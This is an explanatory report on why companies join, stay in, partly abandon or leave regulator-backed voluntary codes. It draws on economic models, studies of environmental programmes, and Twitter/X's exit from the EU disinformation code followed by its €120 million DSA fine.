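# Why companies stay in or withdraw from voluntary industry codes backed by regulators

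## What a regulator-backed voluntary code is and how a company can leave one

A voluntary code is a set of written commitments that a company can sign but is not legally required to sign. Such codes exist for mobile phone content, advertising, online disinformation and, since 2025, general-purpose AI models. A company or organisation that formally accepts all or part of a code is called a signatory. Regulators often encourage these codes, and some give signatories an advantage, such as an easier way to show that they comply with a related law.

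A company can usually leave a code easily. Several of the companies building the most capable AI models have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code), and a signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code. A signatory of the EU's disinformation code only has to notify the Task-force, a standing body of signatories and officials that the Commission chairs. The code then continues among the remaining signatories, according to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's page *The Code*.

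Few companies use these exits. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, records only one platform, Twitter (now X) in 2023, as having completely left the 2022 version of the disinformation code. Signatories were still publishing their reports in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Australia's similar code has no enforcement powers behind it, yet *Disinformation and misinformation*, a data report from the country's communications regulator, ACMA, lists eight signatories, including Apple, Google, Meta and TikTok.

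Most companies stay in voluntary codes even though the commitments cost money and leaving is formally free. Part of the reason seems to be that "staying" covers several quite different kinds of conduct. Another part is the legal effect of signing, which varies enormously between codes.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and statutory regulation

*Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), a policy statement from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, sets out the usual distinctions between types of regulation. In self-regulation, an industry runs its own scheme without formal oversight from a government or regulator. Ofcom's example is the Internet Watch Foundation, which industry set up and which standardised how companies report and take down abusive images of children.

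In co-regulation, industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority assesses, supervises or enforces them. British television advertising is co-regulated. Ofcom used to enforce the advertising code itself, but passed that work to the Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded body. In statutory regulation, the law or a regulator sets the rules and public authorities enforce them. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, whether or not it has signed any codes.

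Co-regulation depends on a regulatory backstop, the law or authority that can act against a company if the code fails or the company leaves it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which covers audiovisual media, calls a legislative backstop an important success factor for codes. In a note in the House of Lords Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013), Ofcom explained that when commercial interests and the public interest diverge, a purely self-regulatory scheme has nothing to keep it from breaking down, whereas participants in co-regulation have to find a solution or face a sanction. Ofcom added that co-regulation also struggles in these conditions, though usually less.

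The boundaries are blurry in practice, and Ofcom prefers to describe a continuum. No authority backs the Internet Watch Foundation's own procedures, but the images it handles are illegal and the police can act on them. Ofcom also found that most self-regulatory schemes had started at least partly because the industry feared a statute. A proposed or possible law can therefore serve partly as a backstop, as long as companies believe it might be passed. In Australia, the government tried to bring the disinformation code under a co-regulatory model, with enforcement powers for ACMA, but the attempt collapsed at the end of 2024. That left the industry's code as the only instrument on the subject, according to researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

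### Five positions a company can take

A company's simplest option is to refuse to sign a code, but it can also refuse only part of one. The AI developer xAI accepted one of the GPAI Code's three chapters. It hasn't withdrawn from the other two, because it never accepted them. Existing signatories can face the same choice again, because the European Commission will invite them to sign the new version when the GPAI Code's text changes.

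Full withdrawal means that a signatory ends its participation in the whole code, as Twitter did.

Partial withdrawal means that a signatory stays in the code but gives up some of its commitments. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation makes this easy. It contains 43 commitments and 128 more specific measures, and each signatory lists the ones it will carry out in a "subscription document". The code lets a signatory later unsubscribe from any that are no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for its services, and "practicable" can be read broadly. The signatory has to give reasons and discuss a draft with the Task-force first, but the clause mentions no veto.

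Nominal adherence means remaining a signatory to a code without carrying out its commitments. *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2024) calls it "bluewashing" when companies enjoy the reputation of belonging to a code while doing little to follow it. When Ofcom assesses a proposed scheme, it asks separately whether companies would have a reason to stay out and whether those that joined would have a reason to cheat. The answers can differ because members can benefit more easily than outsiders from the reputation that other members' efforts have earned.

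Finally, the body that administers a code can remove a signatory. The industry association DIGI, which administers Australia's code, removed X in 2023 after X had closed the channel through which users could report misinformation during a referendum campaign, according to iTnews' *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"*. Information Age's *X kicked off misinformation code for serious breach* reported that X never lodged a defence. Expulsion is an odd penalty because the company may no longer value its membership. Reset Tech Australia had brought the complaint, and in its *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, its executive director called removal a last resort that represented a breakdown in engagement.

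People often judge whether companies are keeping to a code by counting its signatories, but this count only reflects some kinds of exit. It falls when a company withdraws fully or the administrator removes one, without showing which happened. It misses refusal, because a company that never signed was never counted. It also misses partial withdrawal and nominal adherence, because a company that has dropped half its commitments, or ignores all of them, is still a signatory.

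The EU disinformation code shows how misleading a count of signatories can be. The total rose from 34 in June 2022 to 42 in February 2025, even though over roughly the same period Twitter left and Google and Microsoft, among others, backed out of fact-checking commitments, as Interface describes. Of the 42 names listed in the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, 18 were fact-checkers or civil society and research groups, which run no large platform and have little to give up. Three more (LinkedIn, Microsoft Ads and Microsoft Bing) belong to one company. Some were trade associations, whose signatures don't bind their members.

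The GPAI Code has the same problem on a smaller scale. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 names, with a note that xAI signed only one chapter. Meta is absent, but a reader who saw only the total would not know that.

### What a signature is worth in law

The legal effect of signing runs from nothing at all to permission to trade. The burden of proof moves along the way.

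| Legal effect of signing | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|
| None | The regulator must prove a breach of whatever general law applies, exactly as it would against a non-signatory. |
| Evidence of good faith | The regulator must still prove the breach. The company can offer its signature and its conduct as signs that it tried, and the regulator decides how much they weigh. |
| A factor that lowers a fine | The regulator has already proved the breach. The company argues for a smaller penalty. |
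| A means of demonstrating compliance | The company must show that it complies and may use the code as its evidence. The regulator judges whether the evidence is enough. |
| A presumption of conformity | The company has to show only that it follows the standard. Whoever disagrees must prove that it breaks the law all the same. |
| A condition of market access | The company must show that it belongs before it may trade. The regulator has to prove nothing except that it doesn't. |

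A single code can have several of these effects at once, and the GPAI Code has at least three. According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put everything into practice. Signatories can also use the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but they lose that advantage for any chapter they opt out of.

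Third, signing a code can affect fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount of a fine. Lawyers tend to read rules of this kind as favourable to signatories. The law firm Morais Leitão, for example, describes adherence to a separate EU code on AI-generated content as a potential mitigating factor. But Article 101 doesn't specify whether commitments should raise or lower the fine. A regulator could presumably also hold a broken commitment against a company, which would make signing a code without following it riskier than it looks.

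Most of the confusion about these codes comes from mixing up a means of demonstrating compliance with a presumption of conformity. A company can point to a document it claims to follow in either case, but only a presumption requires the regulator to produce evidence that the company has not complied. Without one, the regulator can simply answer that following the document was not enough. EU law attaches presumptions to some technical standards, and companies would like codes to work the same way, but so far most do not. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the code on AI-generated content makes compliance easier to prove without creating a genuine presumption. Under the DSA's recitals, which explain how the law is meant to work, participating in a code does not in itself count as compliance either.

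The DSA does put some pressure on platforms to take part, because the Commission may count an unexplained refusal of its invitation to join a code against them. Griffin concludes that participation is "all but inescapable" for the largest platforms. This is a persuasive reading of the legal text, but as a prediction of what companies will do it has a counterexample in Twitter, which left anyway. Interface also regards these codes as binding in practice. The Commission had warned Twitter that leaving would bring closer scrutiny, but Interface observed in November 2025 that the warning had so far led to nothing.

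At the extreme, a code is barely voluntary. Ofcom mentions dispute resolution schemes that British communications providers must join by law, so a company can avoid joining only by staying out of the business. EU codes of practice for AI have not gone that far. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that they are not law unless the authorities formally make them binding.

Unless the code determines market access, a company that leaves it is still bound by the statute behind it. If the company had relied on the code to demonstrate compliance, it now has to make its own case that it complies. Leaving frees it only from commitments that went further than the statute, so the appeal of leaving depends a good deal on how much of the code merely restates the law.

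### What differs from one code to the next

Seven features seem likely to matter for whether a company stays, leaves or quietly thins out its commitments.

- Legal benefit. This is the strongest of the effects in the table that a signatory gets, and that it loses by going.
- Strength of the backstop. It matters what an authority could do to a company outside the code, and whether anyone expects the authority to do it. Reset Tech Australia claimed that X engages with regulators around the world in proportion to the penalties they can impose. That is a complainant's view of its opponent, but it is a testable one.
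- Cost of the commitments. This includes staff, lost revenue and reporting. The largest platforms in the disinformation code report every six months, and other signatories once a year. Ofcom warns that badly shared costs can keep smaller companies out altogether.
- Visibility of leaving. Twitter's exit drew a public rebuke from a vice-president of the Commission. A platform that drops a single commitment files a revised document, which far fewer people will read.
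- Outside checking. Audits make nominal adherence harder to sustain. They may also push companies towards partial withdrawal, because an auditor checks a platform against the commitments it still holds. Interface worries that a platform could shed the difficult ones, pass the audit on the remainder and then cite the result in its own defence.
- Behaviour of rivals. Ofcom wants a scheme to cover a very high proportion of the market, partly so that it can act independently of any one member. A lone leaver also stands out in a way that the fourth or fifth does not.
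- Pressure from other governments. A company may sign a code to satisfy one government and find that another dislikes it. Interface finds it unsurprising that platforms cut their EU commitments at a time when doing so could please the US administration. This is an inference from timing and incentives, and the platforms' own main argument was different: they pointed to the legal risk that would come with audits.

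## What economic theory and studies of voluntary programmes say about staying and leaving

Most of the research on voluntary codes concerns pollution, because researchers can measure emissions. Economists and political scientists have two main explanations for why a company would take on costs that no law imposes. It may hope to prevent a law or get a milder one, or it may want a reputation that only members of the code enjoy. Companies that joined for different reasons will leave in different circumstances.

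### Signing to head off a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while a possible law hangs over them. They took the question up again in a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In its simplest form the argument has three steps:

1. The regulator offers the company an agreement that would cost it C_V.
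2. The company accepts or refuses.
3. If it refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p, and the law costs the company C_L. If no law passes, the company pays nothing.

A company that cares only about its expected costs accepts the agreement when

C_V ≤ p × C_L

Companies can often achieve the same result more cheaply under a voluntary agreement than under a statute, because they can choose their own methods. The regulator weighs a certain but modest improvement from an agreement against the chance of a larger one from legislation. Usually there is a range of terms that both sides prefer to waiting for the legislature, and their relative bargaining power determines where in that range they settle. A weak threat of legislation may therefore lead to a weak agreement rather than none.

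The model is about signing, but it also applies to staying if the company repeats the calculation every year. If p halves, the most that the company will pay halves too, so a code that was worth its cost can stop being worth it even if its terms stay the same. Threats can fade, for instance when a bill fails to pass, as Australia's did. The company then has a reason to leave or to ask for easier terms.

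Less obviously, the same thing happens if the law passes. Once a law is certain whatever the company does, there is nothing left to head off. The code will then keep its members only if it helps them in some other way, such as by making the new law easier to comply with. (The GPAI Code started out in this position, since the AI Act came first.)

Money that a company has already spent on meeting a code also affects whether it stays. A manufacturer that has rebuilt a plant can't recover that money by leaving, whereas a platform that pays fact-checkers every month can leave and stop paying them. Codes that require a large investment at the start may therefore retain members better than codes that require continuous spending.

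Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, focused on the public rather than the regulator. In their model, consumers who want a law must first spend time and money organising for it, so companies can deter them by cleaning up just enough that a law would add too little to be worth the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. The model also seems to allow a company to backslide somewhat later, since campaigners would have to spend time and money organising again.

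Segerson and Miceli's simplest case takes the probability of legislation, p, as given, but companies can influence it by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) models that probability as the outcome of a lobbying contest. A company that can lobby the threat away has less reason to stay in a code.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, was more sceptical that a serious threat exists. He considered agreements in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to companies that reach certain goals. Governments may use these weak tools because political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. If Lyon is right about a programme, its members could stay for years without any threat, because staying costs them little.

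Threatening a whole industry with a law also invites free riding, in which a company benefits from others' efforts without contributing. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) examines this problem. If enough companies meet the target, every company escapes the law, including those that did nothing. But a company that expects the effort to fail without it may still prefer contributing to facing the law. The likely result is a core of companies that follow the code and a fringe that benefits without doing so. A company in the core can try to limit free riding by making its own effort depend on its rivals', as TikTok did with some of its commitments under the EU disinformation code.

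### Signing to join a club

When an industry prevents a new law, outsiders benefit as much as members. The club model, which the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed for environmental programmes, is based instead on a benefit that only members get. Customers, investors and inspectors can't easily judge each company separately, so they treat membership as a sign of good conduct. Economists call this shared reputation a club good because one member can use it without leaving less for the others, and the club can exclude non-members.

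A code's reputation depends on how its members behave on average, so each member is tempted to let the others earn it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study of the American chemical industry, King and Lenox distinguish two problems. One is adverse selection, in which the companies with the worst records join because they have the most to hide. The other is moral hazard, in which members do less than they promised because nobody can check or punish them. King and Lenox also compare membership to insurance, because after an accident a company can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

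If outsiders realise that some members perform poorly, membership loses its value. The cleanest members then have the most reason to leave, since they could earn a better reputation on their own records. Their departure lowers the average performance of the remaining members further, and the programme may collapse. A company that joined for the reputation therefore has a reason to leave when other members embarrass it, but no particular reason to leave when a bill fails.

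Audits, published results and penalties can all slow this process. But voluntary clubs can't punish members very hard, because antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors may impose on one another, and a member facing a penalty can resign.

### The decision to stay as an inequality

Most real codes offer a mixture of these benefits. A company should stay, on a narrow financial view, as long as

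E + R + L ≥ K

- K is the extra cost of staying. It includes only what the company would save by leaving, so it omits money already spent and anything that the law requires anyway.
- E is the expected saving in enforcement. Signatories may face fewer inspections or lower fines. Innes and Sam (2008), in their work on voluntary pollution programmes, draw on an older argument that even small fines can change behaviour, because inspectors concentrate on "bad" firms and companies want to stay out of that group.
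- R is the reputational gain from being inside rather than outside. It includes whatever embarrassment leaving would cause.
- L is the value of the company's effect on future law. It equals the change in the probability of a law that results from this company's staying, multiplied by what the law would cost it.

In an invented example, the code costs a company €10 million a year. Membership lowers the company's chance of a €60 million penalty from 10% to 5%, so E is €3 million. Its reputation as a member is worth €2 million. A pending bill would cost it €80 million, and membership lowers the bill's chance of passing from 40% to 30%, so L is €8 million. The government then abandons the bill, which reduces L to zero.

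| € million a year (invented) | Bill pending | Bill abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in enforcement (E) | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation (R) | 2 | 2 |
| Effect on future law (L) | 8 | 0 |
| Total benefit | 13 | 5 |
| Extra cost of the code (K) | 10 | 10 |
| Better choice | Stay | Leave |

The company does better to keep part of the code, if it can, than to leave. Suppose it drops commitments that cost €6 million but keeps its name on the list, and regulators and the public barely notice. Its costs fall to €4 million against benefits of €5 million, so partial withdrawal is worth more to it than full withdrawal. Nominal adherence is even cheaper until somebody checks, and it would have tempted the company even while the bill was pending.

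Full withdrawal should therefore be rare wherever a company can quietly do less to comply. It makes sense mainly when the code is all-or-nothing, when outsiders check compliance closely, or when membership becomes an embarrassment, making R negative.

The incentive to free ride depends on L. If a company is one of a thousand, its departure hardly changes the chance of a law, so its L is close to zero even when the threat to the industry is severe. If it is one of five, L can be the largest term.

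### Who joins

Responsible Care is the voluntary programme researchers know best. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association of the American chemical industry, created it in 1989, when the industry had a poor reputation. The accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

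Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own emission targets and assessed their own progress. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members among about 1,500 chemical firms. The 130 firms that belonged in 1990 tended to be larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals. Such firms lose most when the industry's reputation suffers, so their membership fits the idea that a core group of firms sustains the code. But members also tended to pollute more than other firms of their size and sector, and to operate in dirtier sectors. That looks like adverse selection, although King and Lenox acknowledge that members may simply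 have reported their emissions more carefully.

The pattern was different in the electricity industry. In the Climate Challenge programme, American utilities promised the US Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. The industry wanted to show that no law was needed, and the department said openly that an effective voluntary effort might make one unnecessary. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers 132 utilities, which produced 61% of American electricity between 1995 and 2000.

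Utilities that joined at an official ceremony in March 1995 faced more political pressure in their states than those that joined later. They also depended more on regulators, had closer links to the trade association, were more visible and had invested more in environmental improvements before joining.

Dirtier firms joined Responsible Care, while greener utilities were quick to join Climate Challenge. The difference may come from what each programme offered. The Department of Energy had suggested that utilities might receive credit under a future law for registered emissions cuts, which gave companies with real cuts a reason to register them. Responsible Care offered a better reputation, which dirtier companies needed more.

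Staying out could also bring bad publicity. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group called the Council on Economic Priorities named Virginia Power among the country's most polluting companies, partly because the utility hadn't joined. Late joiners may have signed largely to avoid this kind of attention.

### What members do once they have joined

King and Lenox measured performance using data on 3,606 plants from a federal inventory of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and sector, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were from the prediction.

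From 1990, members of Responsible Care improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. The difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time. That estimate rests on little data, because only firms that joined or left during the period can show the effect of membership. The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is therefore weak, though there is stronger evidence that it failed to make them better than non-members.

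Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, membership shielded companies from some of that attention.

The industry later replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to its reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often on third parties to check them.

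Climate Challenge let each utility choose its own target and had no penalties for missing it. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found no significant difference overall between the emission reductions of participants and non-participants. Early joiners reduced their emissions significantly more than non-participants, but late joiners did no better than non-participants. The result for late joiners is some of the clearest statistical evidence of companies joining a voluntary programme in name only.

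Whether joining caused the early joiners' reductions is less clear, because they had started investing before the programme existed and might have continued without it. The date a company signed may mostly reflect what kind of company it is.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied when companies follow through on a promise to regulate themselves, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

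The finding about threats can probably be reconciled with the Climate Challenge results, where the utilities under the most political pressure did the most. A hostile state legislature is a diffuse threat to everyone, and a utility that responds early is partly acting on its own judgement. By contrast, a company that signs because an official has threatened it with a penalty may do only enough to satisfy the official. This is a problem for regulators, because the explicit threat that gets a reluctant company to sign may also weaken its commitment, unless someone keeps monitoring the company afterwards.

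### Who leaves

There is less statistical evidence on leaving. The reasons companies join can't be assumed to explain why they stay, because a company may join for one reason and stay for another. Poor performers may also stay, since a member that does nothing to meet the code has little to gain by resigning, so studies of performance are not a good guide to who leaves.

Climate Challenge is an example of the second problem. Its founding memorandum let utilities quit whenever they chose, "without penalty". But a utility that had set itself an easy target, and faced no consequences for missing it, would have saved almost nothing by quitting, so K in the inequality was close to zero. Few departures from a programme like this would be little evidence of commitment.

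The club model implies that clean companies should leave first, to avoid being associated with dirtier members. King and Lenox tested this directly by examining firms that left Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996, and found no sign of it. Compared with non-members, the leavers were larger, dirtier for their sector and concentrated in dirtier sectors, much as members generally were. Membership grew from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996, so joiners must have outnumbered leavers.

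This evidence against unravelling is useful but limited. King and Lenox compared leavers with firms outside the programme and left continuing members out of that calculation, so the comparison between leavers and stayers is indirect. Leaving Responsible Care also meant leaving the trade association. Nash points out that outsiders can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining, but a company that resigns presumably loses its say in what the association lobbies for. Some firms may have tolerated the code to keep that say.

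King and Lenox take the fixed-effects result to suggest that firms didn't significantly change their performance after joining or leaving. If membership changed little about what firms did, the code seems to have failed before any of them left, although regulators tend to treat an exit as the moment of failure.

*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* uses a ten-year panel of data from the chemical industry to test two explanations for why companies stay in voluntary programmes when they could leave and free ride. Companies might stay for a benefit that only participants receive, as in the club model, or to sustain an institution that benefits the whole industry, including non-members. The evidence was consistent with the second explanation.

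This result is slightly surprising, because a company motivated by the common benefit ought to be tempted to let others provide it. It makes sense if the companies that stay think the programme might fail without them. A large company such as DuPont has so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it may gain from supporting the programme even if smaller firms contribute nothing. But the finding comes from one industry, and if a code gave signatories a stronger legal benefit, companies might stay for the more selfish reason of keeping that benefit.

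### From many small polluters to a few very large companies

Most of the firms in the Responsible Care study were obscure. King and Lenox measured visibility by asking business students whether they recognised a company's name or brands, and the average firm scored under 4%. A company like that can join, shirk or resign without anyone outside the industry noticing. Google and Meta can't do so unnoticed, so a public exit should damage their reputations much more.

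Companies also have less reason to free ride when a code has few signatories. If one of five leaves, the government may well conclude that the code has failed and legislate. Each company therefore has more reason to stay than a chemical firm had as one of 1,500. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that cooperation is easier in small groups for roughly this reason.

Nuclear power offers some support. Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's self-regulatory body, and concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who discuss Rees's work, note that the institute involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, but also that regulation had reduced competition between those companies and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind the scheme as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute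 twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Large platforms and frontier AI developers are also few in number, but they compete fiercely, and whether they face a regulator with comparable power depends on the code.

Being indispensable also gives a company leverage. A regulator can tolerate losing a minor solvent manufacturer, but it would be embarrassed if the leading developers abandoned a code on general-purpose AI. A large signatory can therefore bargain for weaker commitments by threatening to leave, and it may never have to do so. It can also lobby against the law behind the code, which lowers the p that gave it a reason to sign. The statistical models above mostly treat regulatory pressure as something companies respond to but don't influence, an assumption that is doubtful for the very largest companies.

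The findings on performance probably carry over to the newer codes better than those on exit, because they depend less on the number of companies. Members of any size can sign a commitment and ignore it if nobody checks. Checking may be harder in the newer codes. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law made thousands of plants report the same chemicals every year, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Disinformation and AI safety have no standard unit of measurement comparable to pounds of a chemical. With only a handful of signatories, researchers also can't average out the effects of one owner, one election or one lawsuit, so they have to examine what changed for each company before it left.

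## Twitter's exit from the EU disinformation code and its stay in the hate speech code

Twitter left the EU disinformation code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. It stayed in the EU code on illegal hate speech and signed a revised version in January 2025 under its new name, X. Comparing the two decisions helps separate the possible reasons for leaving, because both involved the same owner, regulator and main law.

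### How Twitter left

Twitter signed the first disinformation code in 2018, along with Facebook and Google. That version was self-regulatory, but reviews of its early years recommended something closer to co-regulation, and in 2021 the European Commission published guidance on what a stronger code should contain. Industry drafted the new text, but Griffin notes that participants generally understood that the Commission would reject anything below its expectations. The strengthened code appeared in June 2022. Its preamble said it aimed to become an official code under the DSA, so Twitter's management at the time knew the commitments might soon carry some legal weight.

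Musk took over Twitter in October 2022 and cut thousands of jobs. He slashed whole departments, including those that moderated content, according to *EU* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster DW. The company also lost its entire Brussels office, which presumably included the staff who dealt with the Commission.

In February 2023 the Commission published the platforms' reports on how they were carrying out the code. Twitter was the only major platform that had not submitted a complete report. Its report was short of data and contained no commitment to empower fact-checkers, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says*. By then Twitter's membership was largely nominal.

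Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, announced Twitter's withdrawal from the disinformation code in a tweet on Friday 26 May 2023. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation on 25 August, when the DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, called the decision irresponsible but said the code remained strong. *'Bye, bye birdie'* (Carbonaro and Khatsenkova, 2023) reported that France's digital minister threatened to ban Twitter if it refused to comply with the DSA.

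Twitter gave no public reason at the time and did not confirm that it had left. In *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Hendrix (2023) reports emailing the company for confirmation and receiving a poop emoji.

Any account of Twitter's motives is therefore an inference. DW presented the exit as another step in Musk's loosening of moderation to create a digital town square that put free speech first. Musk had told the BBC in April that Twitter had less misinformation than when he bought it. Many experts disagreed, but if Musk believed this, he would have seen little point in paying for more fact-checking.

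Twitter may also have left to save money. Its incomplete report suggests that it no longer had enough staff to write a full one, although the report could also be incomplete because nobody at the company cared about it.

The timing also made leaving attractive. The Commission had designated Twitter as a very large online platform on 25 April, a month before the exit. The DSA had already passed, so staying in the code could no longer help prevent it. The code was also being brought into the DSA framework, under which auditors would check each signatory's commitments. A company that disliked those commitments had good reason to leave before then. This explanation fits the dates well, but there is no direct evidence that anyone at Twitter reasoned this way.

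### What the DSA attaches to codes

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and to take measures against them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public debate, health and children. The articles leave open how much a platform has to do about each one. Codes are supposed to supply the detail, and the DSA gives them legal significance in several places:

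- Under Article 35(1)(h), taking part in a code can itself be one of the measures by which a platform reduces a risk.
- Under Article 45, the Commission encourages the industry to draw up codes. When a significant risk affects several very large platforms, it may invite them to write a code with specific measures and regular reporting. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, then monitor whether the code achieves its aims.
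- Under recital 104, the Commission may take into account a platform's refusal of such an invitation "without proper explanations" when it decides whether the platform has broken the DSA.
- Under Article 75, a platform that has broken the DSA may offer to join a code as part of its plan to put things right.

None of this obliges companies to sign. Recital 103 protects their freedom to decide whether to take part, but also calls it important that very large platforms adhere to specific codes in certain circumstances. Griffin calls this combination paradoxical and arguably disingenuous.

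### Are the codes really voluntary?

Two legal scholars responded to the exit within weeks. Vander Maelen and Griffin, in *Twitter’s retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, argued that the largest platforms have little real choice about DSA codes, and Griffin developed the argument in her 2024 article. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The duty to reduce systemic risks is so vague that no platform can be sure what satisfies it, and the Commission has wide discretion in deciding.
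2. A code lists concrete measures that the Commission has helped to shape. Following them is the most straightforward way to show compliance.
3. A platform that refuses an invitation without good reasons, or fails an audit against a code it has signed, hands the Commission evidence of an infringement.
4. An infringement can lead to a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue.
5. A very large platform that wants to limit this risk will therefore sign and comply.

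Both scholars see support for this in Jourová's reaction to the exit. She accepted that the code was voluntary but promised that the EU would scrutinise Twitter's compliance with the law "vigorously and urgently". Griffin takes this to confirm that the Commission is open to treating a breach of a voluntary code as a breach of Article 35. That seems to go further than her statement, since a platform could in principle comply with the law by reducing its risks through means other than the code.

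Vander Maelen and Griffin had mixed feelings about their conclusion. They thought codes with legal force might finally make platforms act on harassment or disinformation, but that the Commission could also use the threat of proceedings to push companies into "voluntarily" suppressing lawful, politically controversial speech that no legislature had voted to restrict.

Twitter fits this argument poorly, because it left the disinformation code when leaving was supposed to be too risky for a very large platform. Vander Maelen and Griffin partly conceded this, writing that the discussion might seem overly academic for Twitter under its "erratic new owner" and that the status of codes mattered more for how TikTok, Meta and Google would behave. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the argument depend on how much a company's management worries about legal risk, as well as on the law.

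Twitter's exit in May 2023 is also an imperfect test of whether codes are in effect mandatory, because the DSA's duties did not yet apply to Twitter and the Commission had not yet recognised the disinformation code under Article 45. Recital 104 concerns refusing an invitation to take part in a code, and it is unclear whether leaving one counts. The period since 2025 is a better test, because the code gained official status that year and X remained outside it. If codes are in effect mandatory, the Commission would be expected to hold X's absence against it at some point.

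### The €120 million fine

The Commission opened formal DSA proceedings against X in December 2023. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. This came a month after Interface had observed that Jourová's warning had led to nothing, so it would be natural to read the fine as the delayed price of leaving. The decision itself doesn't support that reading. Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, sets out the three breaches:

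- Deceptive design (Article 25(1)). Users could buy X's blue checkmark without any meaningful check of their identity, so the mark gave a false impression of authenticity.
- Advertising repository (Article 39). X's public archive of adverts lacked clear information about their content and who had paid for them, and it was hard to access.
- Data for researchers (Article 40(12)). X failed to give researchers effective access to public data.

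X owed all three duties whether or not it had signed a code. The Commission based the fine on the nature of the breaches, their gravity in terms of affected users, and how long they lasted, according to the press release carried by EU Reporter.

X's breaches overlap with the disinformation code, which covers the transparency of political advertising and researchers' access to data. If X had stayed and kept its commitments, it might have had a better advertising archive and given researchers better access to data. But TikTok's experience suggests that signing the code would not have been enough to protect X. TikTok had signed, and the Commission still reached preliminary findings against its advertising repository in May 2025. TikTok then promised to show adverts in full and to update the archive within 24 hours. The Commission made those promises binding on the same day that it fined X. TikTok's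 willingness to settle seems to explain the different outcomes better than its membership of the code, although companies that settle may also be more likely to stay in codes.

X still had to fix the breaches. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the archive and data access and gave it six months to carry the plan out, although the Board for Digital Services had found the plan inadequate overall. An independent auditor will check the measures, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Under Article 75, X could have offered to rejoin the disinformation code as part of this plan, but there is no sign that it did.

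The Commission still has other investigations open. In January 2026 it began one into Grok, the AI tool built into X, over illegal content such as manipulated sexual images. It also widened its existing inquiry into the systems X uses to recommend posts. These cases involve Articles 34 and 35, under which a code could count as evidence. A decision on disinformation would properly test Griffin's argument, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one against X.

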